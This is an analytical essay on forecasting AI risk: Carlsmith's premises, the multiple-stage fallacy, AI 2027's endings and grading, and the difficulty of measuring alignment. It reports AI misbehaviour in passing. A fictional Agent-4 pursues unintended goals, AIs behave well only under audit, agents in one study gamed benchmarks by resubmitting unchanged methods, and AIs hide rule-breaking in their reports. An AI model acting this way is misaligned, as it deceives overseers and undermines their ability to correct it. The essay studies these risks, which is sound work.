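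Psychologists also disagree about how much of the effect comes from the word "probable", which people often use to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman found that the error was much less common when they asked for numbers of cases. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher second estimate. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% made the error, and when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share fell to 11%. A reader of a scenario can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many contain the outcome, then how many of those reach it by the route in the story.

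Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so their figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting.

### When the possibilities add up to more than 100%

Detail can also distort a forecast when the forecaster imagines many different futures. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters, reports exercises in which experts judged the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada and for Japan and worked through scenarios of how each might come about. The futures excluded one another, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises the totals were well above that. The effect was stronger among those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the study,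 but they also found it easier to believe in many different scenarios.

Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 70% chance of staying united and a 30% chance of breaking up. She then imagines a break-up after a referendum, a court ruling or an economic crisis, and 20% seems right for each. The chance of a break-up is now 60%, and if she keeps the 70% for staying united, the total is 130%. She can scale everything down to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is then 46%, up from 30%. A total above 100% means that at least one estimate is wrong, but she can't tell from it which one to change. Her original 30% may have been too low because she hadn't thought of the court ruling.

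The organisers of a later forecasting tournament tried to keep the benefits of scenarios while avoiding this problem. They taught some participants to imagine more futures, but also warned them about incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster who knows the conjunction rule can write down each step of an argument, give each a probability and multiply them. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later wrote AI 2027.

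The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry them out. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 65% | 75% |
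| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 0.5% |
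| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **44%** | **30%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. His low and high estimates for the premises gave products of about 1% and about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in several premises could produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by about 15%, so that 40% became 46%, would have doubled the product.

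The 12 reviewers whose comments he published disagreed far more. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The median was about 3%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low".

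Multiplying the probabilities of several steps magnifies small disagreements about each one. Each of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is at most 2.4 times Carlsmith's, but their product is more than eight times Carlsmith's. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was even higher, at 65%, partly because he distrusted this way of reaching an answer.

### Multiplying down to almost nothing

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two was then 25%, but prediction markets implied 75%.

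Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, uses this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this method can make almost any outcome look improbable, including ones that go on to happen. Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely went wrong in the later stages, where he should have asked how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to survive the first four.

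The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. This is hard because each success is evidence about the steps still to come. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and the forecaster thinks there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in the second, a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, every step looks 50% likely. But if the first step happens, the world is probably the first kind, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance, and each later step has a chance of nearly 90% once the steps before it have happened.

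| Calculation | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Multiply six chances of 50% | 1.6% |
| Update after each step | 27% |
| Also allow a 10% chance of another route if a step fails | 34% |

Most of the difference comes from the connection between the steps. The alternative route matters less here, but it would matter more for an outcome that can happen in many ways.

Experts update too little even when they see a surprising event happen. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that Tetlock's foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Forecasters probably update even less on events they only imagine. In the ten-step scenario, giving each step 80% when the right figure is 90% lowers the probability of the whole scenario from 35% to 11%.

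Carlsmith discussed this danger in his report. He made every probability conditional on the earlier premises, and noted that the product is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it did not look attractive to use. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak support, because he had made the numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

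The reviewers' answers suggest that people don't judge the steps independently. Ten of them gave separate figures for the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, and the fifth, on whether failures would grow into permanent loss of power. The five who gave the third premise at least 65% gave the fifth an average of 76%, while the other five averaged 35%, even though all ten were supposed to assume when answering the fifth that alignment had turned out to be hard. A general outlook, perhaps about how competently people respond to danger, may have shaped both answers, though ten people are too few to settle the matter. If it did, someone who rates the third premise at 15% should ask whether, supposing they are wrong about it, the same outlook has also made them too hopeful about the fifth.

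Lifland and Soares objected to the length of Carlsmith's argument and to its framing in terms of catastrophe. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If there are six and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. But one could also list six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe. If each of those has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%. Someone who tends to answer "probably" to every question will therefore get a low risk from the first list and a high risk from the second. Carlsmith tried a version phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but he again chose figures that matched his original answer.

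Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should give up on multiplying stages, calling it "a doomed methodology". His other main example was the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he knew of no likely alternative route. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps fully, and that his first version had included so many kinds of "other" failure that together they had a 75% chance of preventing success. But he thought the method was usually better than guessing the answer directly. He said it does fairly well when businesses use it to estimate, for example, how many people will visit a website, open an account and then buy something.

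The business example shows that the method can work when people have data on each step, such as records of thousands of customers opening accounts. There is no comparable record of civilisations building advanced AI. Neither Yudkowsky's two examples nor jefftk's experience is a systematic test, so there is no good measure of how much the method understates the probability of one-off events. Keeping the steps and checking the result against a direct estimate of the outcome seems better than dropping the steps, because a direct estimate also contains hidden assumptions.

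The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing more routes to an outcome is not a safe correction either. If ten separate routes each have a 2% chance and at most one can happen, the total is 20%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, which still sounds cautious, gets 50%. Tetlock's experts made much the same error.

### What scenarios are good for

The conjunction rule limits how much anyone should believe the story in AI 2027 as written, but it constrains the chance of superhuman AI much less. If a different company built the superhuman coder, or the same company built it a month later, the story would be wrong but the broader forecast would be almost unaffected. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of all the story's events and treat the tiny result as the chance of superhuman AI.

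Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of judging how likely something is. They also pointed out that a more specific forecast can be more useful despite being less likely to be right. A prediction of 6% to 9% inflation, for example, may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%. A scenario is more specific still, and so even less likely to come true.

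Writing a dated story can also expose contradictions between separate forecasts. Someone who predicts that AI will do most research by 2028 and that governments will barely react before 2035 would have to explain what officials do in the years between. This worked only partly for AI 2027. Its authors kept the story's dates even when their own timelines forecasts gave later ones, and writing the story gave them no way to notice errors inside the model, such as the faulty uplift formula.

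Explicit steps make it easier to see where people disagree. Thorstad's estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the table shows that most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises. Debating when such systems will arrive would do little to narrow this gap, because Thorstad thinks early arrival more likely than Carlsmith does. Other researchers can also look for evidence on each step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the evidence for several claims about AI seeking power, and an appendix matches these claims to Carlsmith's premises.

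AI 2027 does this less well. Readers can reject an event in the story, but they often can't tell whether the conclusion depends on it. Hardly any of the people who read drafts looked at the model, which was the easiest part to check, apparently because the narrative drew their attention away from it.

Scenarios can also help people plan without predicting what will happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as a way to organise scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". They compare these scenarios to those of military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario is worth planning for if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and has not received enough preparation. Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which signs would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects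 that take several weeks on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A plan built around such signs doesn't depend on when they appear.

Probability still matters to planners, if only because they can't prepare equally for everything. They also risk preparing too narrowly for the details of one story. A government that rehearsed only the AI 2027 scenario might be ready for a single leading American company but not for five companies at about the same level.

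Many readers took 2027 as the date AI 2027's authors expected, rather than treating the scenario as a planning exercise, although the authors' medians were later. The newspapers that reported a change of mind in January 2026 made this mistake. A blogger who largely defended the forecast made the same mistake in June 2025, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. According to the AI Futures Project's records, he had made that change for AGI in February, before AI 2027 came out.

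The authors had published their probabilities in a supplement, but a year in the title is much easier to remember than a distribution. Readers also had some reason to see the story as a prediction, because its authors had aimed for the most likely course on the large questions. Military planners do not usually present a scenario as their best guess.

Titotal wrote the critique partly because of this misunderstanding. Titotal had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but the story kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views, and some people were basing major decisions on it. Titotal thought they should prefer plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. Defenders of the forecast answered that carrying on as normal is also a bet, and that such plans may not exist in AI policy, where the best plan for the next three years can differ greatly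 from the best plan for the next 30.

Both sides have a point, depending on the decision. An agency can rehearse its response to an AI system that escapes human control even if the story's date is wrong. But a few years' difference could change whether a student should leave university to work on AI safety, so the authors' full range of dates is a better guide for that decision than the story.

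## Forecasting alignment progress without an agreed measure

AI 2027 has two endings, which differ in whether the company keeps control of its AI. Readers can't learn which ending to expect by rerunning the simulations behind the scenario, because the equations for timelines and takeoff cover computing power, coding and research but have no term for whether the company keeps control.

AI 2027 treats an AI as aligned if it has the values and goals its developers intended. Capability is easier to track than alignment because an AI that finishes an eight-hour programming job can evidently do such jobs. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals, because an AI with other goals may have reason to behave well while people can still correct it. The AI Futures Project compares developers to psychologists, since they have to infer an AI's goals from how it has behaved so far. Companies can train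 an AI to follow a written specification, but "they can't check to see whether or not it worked".

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. After *n* tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, so an AI that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

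Alignment has no accepted unit, unlike time horizons, which are measured in hours. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh one kind of failure against another. If a new model flatters users less than the old one but hides its mistakes more often, it is unclear which is better aligned.

Alignment also lacks a long series of measurements to extend. METR's data on time horizons go back to GPT-2, but alignment tests change with the models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that researchers have to choose new benchmark tasks as the old ones become easy for more capable models. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing.

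According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and usually express uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of giving probabilities.

### A map of the disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to put these disputes into one structure. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by Clarke and colleagues, builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that set out some of the main disagreements.

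The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and divided the subject into linked modules. The inputs include progress in hardware and AI methods, and arguments from analogy, such as comparisons with human evolution. These feed into modules on the paths to high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work. Other modules cover how abruptly capabilities grow, whether training produces an AI that pursues goals of its own, and safety research. *Modeling failure modes of high-level machine intelligence* describes the main outputs, which are the ways things could go wrong, including a takeover by AI and a gradual loss of control. An arrow from one item to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second.

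The project's treatment of one research programme, iterated distillation and amplification, comes close to a forecast of alignment progress. In this approach, people use copies of an AI to help them train a better one, then repeat the process. For the programme to succeed in the model, the training objective has to be sound, the method has to compete with other ways of building AI, and the research has to finish in time:

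date of sufficient research < date of high-level machine intelligence

The date on the left depends on investment, on chance, and on whether a late warning speeds up the research. The structure is sensible, but the team had little idea what dates to put in and asked readers for help. It was also unsure how to count research that missed its goal but produced useful ideas. The team found that researchers disagreed about another, more mathematical programme, and didn't agree on what the disagreement was.

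The 2022 software could accept probabilities, and the team hoped to collect them from experts and use them in Monte Carlo simulations. Because experts might use the same word for different things, the team began with a more basic exercise in which people sort terms into groups and explain their choices. At first, only team members took part.

A 2023 follow-up, *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, added numbers, but to the six premises of Carlsmith's argument rather than to the original map, which is much larger. Users can enter their own estimates. The model represents disagreement between experts separately from each expert's uncertainty, since one expert may put a probability at 15% and another at 80%. It covers alignment mainly through Carlsmith's third premise, on how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. It gives that premise a single probability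 rather than a rate of progress that later measurements could show to be wrong.

Participants in a workshop on the follow-up model proposed splitting this premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also thought the model should make clearer how discovering misalignment would affect a decision to deploy an AI.

The follow-up defends modelling partly by citing a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of stalemate, a model turned the discussion towards specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. This is a good reason to map disagreements about AI too. But the organisations in California could inspect the platforms, and mapping the alignment debate can't supply the missing measurements of alignment.

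### What separates AI 2027's endings

AI 2027 is more specific about how alignment might go. In the story, OpenBrain's most advanced model in autumn 2027 is Agent-4. It has goals its developers did not intend, and they have found signs of this. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and trains new models whose written reasoning people can follow. Within months, the company has an aligned AI that is more capable than Agent-4.

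Both endings assume that OpenBrain's training produces a misaligned Agent-4. They diverge because the company makes a different decision in each. The better outcome also requires that the AI's written reasoning reveal its real aims and that the remaining research take only months. If the reasoning is misleading, the company could slow down and still lose control, and a pause of a few months wouldn't be enough if the research took five years.

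AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* addresses the assumption that the endings share. It lists hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers had in mind, or an unintended version of either. Its goals might instead be high scores in training, things that tended to go along with high scores, or things that help with almost any goal, such as resources. In the story, Agent-3 has a badly distorted version of the goals in its specification, and Agent-4 has a mixture of the last two kinds of goal.

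On AXRP, Lifland recalled a low probability for these specific goals. That only somewhat weakens the broader claim that the AI is misaligned, because under several of the other hypotheses the AI also has goals that its developers did not intend.

AI 2027 supports its dates with models of computing power and timelines on its research page, but its goals supplement justifies its assumption "by discussing the possibilities". The argument may be persuasive, but no equation or data series for alignment produces either ending. The assumption that a few months of alignment research would be enough is especially open to doubt, because the good ending depends on it and nobody has measured anything close to it.

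AI Futures Project calls its scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A podcast summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a verified agreement between the two countries and a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

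The same group has therefore written one story in which a pause of months is enough and another that allows ten years. The two are compatible, because a careful plan should include a safety margin. Suppose the time the research would take follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of three years and an 80% interval from six months to 18 years. A six-month pause would then be long enough in 10% of cases, and a ten-year pause in about 80%. These figures are invented, and there are no data for estimating the real ones.

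Plan A is a more robust policy under this uncertainty because it works across a wider range of possible research times. But it is no easier to test as a forecast of alignment, because if governments ignore the plan, nobody will find out whether ten years would have been enough.

### Risk ratings and audits

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model. This document describes the company's tests and often rates the risk of serious harm. A rating of this kind reflects the company's judgement of what could happen when people use the model with particular safeguards, and alignment is only one ingredient. For harm that an AI causes through its own misbehaviour, a simple version would be:

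expected harm = harmful attempts × share that safeguards miss × damage per successful attempt

If better monitoring cuts the share of harmful attempts it misses from 10% to 1%, expected harm falls by 90% even though the AI tries just as often. If a more capable AI does ten times as much damage whenever it succeeds, expected harm rises tenfold with no change in its goals. Companies also rate their own products and may redefine the line between "low" and "moderate" risk.

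Audits come closer to measuring alignment because they look for misbehaviour directly. Petri, an open-source tool, puts a model through simulated situations designed to provoke misbehaviour and scores what it does. But the score also depends on how good the audit is. In this invented example, the AI improves and its audit result gets worse:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the AI misbehaves | 10% | 7% |
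| Share of misbehaviour that the audit detects | 50% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour rate that the audit reports | 5% | 5.6% |

The reported rate can also fall without alignment improving. An AI that learns to recognise audits may behave well only during them, and one that refuses almost every request will do little harm in an audit but be useless to its users. In experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made a model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. These checks help, but they depend on measuring test awareness and refusals.

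### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

Chen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, asked whether AI agents could do part of the work of alignment research. Their August 2026 study used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten failures. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. The study measures improvement on each benchmark like this:

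share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only one. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

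For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the Petri audits and kept their gains on larger models. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents because they could keep revising their methods and the researchers could not.

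This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on failures that already have tests, but it is less useful for measuring how aligned AI is becoming. The researchers used several small models, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Llama-3.2-3B for power seeking, so the ten scores don't describe a single system. The formula also gives the same result for quite different changes. Going from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%, as does going from 90% to 95%.

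Scores can rise through luck as well. The agents produced about 150 scored methods for each failure, and the researchers warn that the best of so many noisy results will look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. The main Petri results are more trustworthy because nobody used them to choose the methods.

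The benchmark scores could also fall without any change in alignment. As models improve, researchers have to replace tasks that have become too easy, and a model will usually do worse on harder replacements.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% for alignment on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Getting that close with about 2,400 training examples is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on this audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results. The study did not test whether the gains in any of its experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it describes its evaluations as "only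 proxies" for misbehaviour in real use.

Using the agents' speed to estimate how much AI will accelerate alignment research would extrapolate from the part of the work that is easiest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that much important alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. AI could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if it isn't trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then believe they had solved a problem when they hadn't, and scores on the ten known failures might continue to improve.

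### What a testable model would need

A model of alignment progress should predict something that people can identify without first agreeing on what alignment is. For example, it could predict the share of long programming jobs in which an AI breaks an explicit rule and then hides the violation in its report. This measure leaves out most of what people mean by alignment, but two researchers with very different views of AI could examine the same job and agree on whether the AI did this.

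The measurement also has to be repeatable. An outside group could keep a secret set of tasks and run every new model on it. Whenever the group changed the tasks or the scoring, it would retest the older models. If their scores moved too, at least part of the change came from the test. To estimate how much misbehaviour it was missing, the group could train some models to break rules secretly and see how often its auditors caught them. Panko tested spreadsheet reviewers in much the same way.

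In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a model of whether oversight keeps pace with AI, and found support for one of the model's several predictions. In general, a correct prediction gives little reason to believe one model over its rivals if they all predicted the same thing.

Suppose one forecaster believes that alignment methods are keeping up with capabilities and predicts hidden rule-breaking in 2% of jobs two years from now. Another believes they are falling behind and predicts 8%. If auditors can detect the behaviour reliably, a test of 1,000 jobs would easily show which prediction is closer, because the typical sampling error is less than one percentage point. If the predictions were 2% and 3%, the result would be closer to the wrong one about 15% of the time. If both forecasters expect the same behaviour and disagree only about the goals behind it, testing more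 jobs won't settle the disagreement unless one of them can predict an observation that the other does not expect.

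## Testing a scenario model against events

Alignment has no agreed measure, but AI 2027 also made claims about revenue, computing power and time horizons, and many of these can now be checked. Events can disprove such claims more easily than they can show that the model behind them is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explained why in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, using models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste.

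Nobody can prove a statement true except in a closed system, where every component is known. An algorithm can be a closed system, so a programmer can check it for a missing subtraction. A model of the real world is open, because nobody fully knows its inputs and something outside it can always affect the outcome. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a writer who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was incomplete rather than false. If a friend had found her at home revising, he couldn't have concluded that it was raining, because she might have stayed in anyway.

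A failed forecast doesn't show which assumption was wrong, and a successful one doesn't rule out other models that predict the same thing. Two errors can also cancel out unnoticed, as happened when the uplift bug made the AI 2027 model fit METR's early data better than it should have. Modellers usually adjust a model until it matches the data, then adjust it again when more data arrive. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models with later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, and several modellers had relied on short runs of data that didn't cover the later conditions.

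Testing is still worthwhile because a model becomes more probable as it agrees with more observations, and more varied ones. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation and stress that it is always partial.

### Wrong inputs and wrong physics

Climate science has a much longer record of forecasts than AI. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) assessed 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to test it.

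A temperature projection can fail because the modeller misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would emit, or because the model responds wrongly to the gas. Only the second is a fault in the physics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore graded each projection twice. They first compared the projected warming with the actual warming over the same years. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause:

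implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming a doubling would cause at the rate of warming per unit of forcing seen so far. A projection passed if the 95% interval for its difference from observations included zero.

On the first test, 10 of the 17 projections passed, four had too much warming, and three had too little. On the second, 14 passed. The most famous projection was made in 1988 by James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because of methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that its warming per unit of forcing was about 20% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

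The second test can also expose a forecast that was right for the wrong reasons. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, but it implied too strong a temperature response to forcing. Several models of that decade exaggerated this response because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm. They also underestimated the forcing because they left out every gas except carbon dioxide. These errors roughly cancelled, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned they could.

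The rise from 10 passes to 14 probably overstates how much the correction helps. The average score was 0.69 on both tests, and the second test is easier to pass because it adds uncertainty about the actual forcing. The second test also works badly when the assumed inputs are very unlike the real ones. Hansen's team ran three scenarios through one model, and the scenario in which forcing stopped growing after 2000 failed the second test, while the other two passed.

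### The same correction for the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 model takes growth in computing power and better algorithms as inputs, and relates the resulting effective compute to the share of work that AI can automate. In 2025, John Crox reran the model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update*. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. Correcting this growth rate alone moved the model's forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

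Most of the error in the inputs came from underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson and Cotra both expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition models and adjusted its result downward. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

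Crox's second change was to cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He estimated that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. Those systems had only about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, while the original model required about 10³⁰ to automate just 1%. If his estimate was right, the model had greatly underestimated what AI could do with a given amount of compute.

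| Version of the model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Newer data on inputs | late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox gave an average of 2030 after allowing for more cautious and more aggressive settings. Astral Codex Ten reports that entering Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030, but about half of the shift comes from Crox's estimate of current automation, which he admitted was hard to ground in data.

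The comparison with climate models therefore holds for the inputs but not for the response. Hausfather and colleagues could test the response against thermometer records. Nobody has seen AI automate the whole economy, and the share of research it can automate today is a rough guess. The rerun shows that Davidson's inputs were too low, but it can't show whether his response or Crox's is right. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, now looks very unlikely. But it combined fast-growing inputs with a strong response, so its failure wouldn't show which of the two was wrong.

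Time horizons allow a better test, because METR measures them regularly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as depending on computing power and algorithms instead of on the calendar. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to double twice in a year and the horizon to double each time. If both double only once, the year-end forecast is wrong, but the assumed relationship between computing power and the horizon is right. Someone who looked only at the date would wrongly conclude that the relationship had weakened. However, the framework assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as computing power for experiments allows. This rules out AI speeding up its own software research without more hardware, a possibility that AI 2027 depends on.

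### How the AI 2027 score works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) came out in February and concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story, and a pace of 0.5 means that it takes twice as long to cover the same ground. Some of the individual results were:

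| Claim | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

There were 15 quantitative predictions, and seven of them were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred to group the predictions by subject first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%. Their reason is sound, since most of their uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But the choice matters when they turn the pace into a date:

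new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / pace

The graders date the story's Automated Coder to the start of 2027. A pace of 84% moves that date to about May 2027, and a pace of 58% moves it to about April 2028. At 65%, the story's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which shifts their estimate for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

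Applying Hausfather and colleagues' method would seem to mean leaving computing power out of the average, because it is an input. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, with a possible exception for the largest single training run. Several measures of what AI could do or how much it helped lagged behind the predictions. If both findings are right, the scenario overestimated what the added computing power would produce, and a single average of all the measures hides this.

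The evidence about the response is unclear because the measured pace depends on the baseline. For the 80% time horizon, the pace was 1.04 against a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, which is the better baseline for testing the model. The pace was 0.66 against the faulty line on the website's graph, which is the better baseline for testing what readers saw.

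AI research uplift scored only 17%, mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting point. When they wrote AI 2027, they hadn't seen METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project later concluded that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the calculation compared a new estimate with the original starting point.

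Suppose, for example, that forecasters believed uplift was 1.3 and predicted it would be 1.5 a year later. They now think it was really 1.1 and has risen to 1.3. Uplift has not increased from the original estimate of 1.3, but it has risen by the predicted 0.2 from the revised estimate of 1.1. The forecast was still wrong about the level, so the low score reflects a real error, but it gives little information about the speed of progress.

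The graders also reviewed the story's descriptions of 2025 but did not score them. They judged most to be on pace, including the prediction of agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Some were easy, such as the account of how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the graders admitted was already true at publication. Others were vague. One reader had taken "frequently updated" models to mean retraining every day or week, and thought the prediction deserved about a B. None of the graded claims covered the takeoff, the AI's hidden goals or the two endings.

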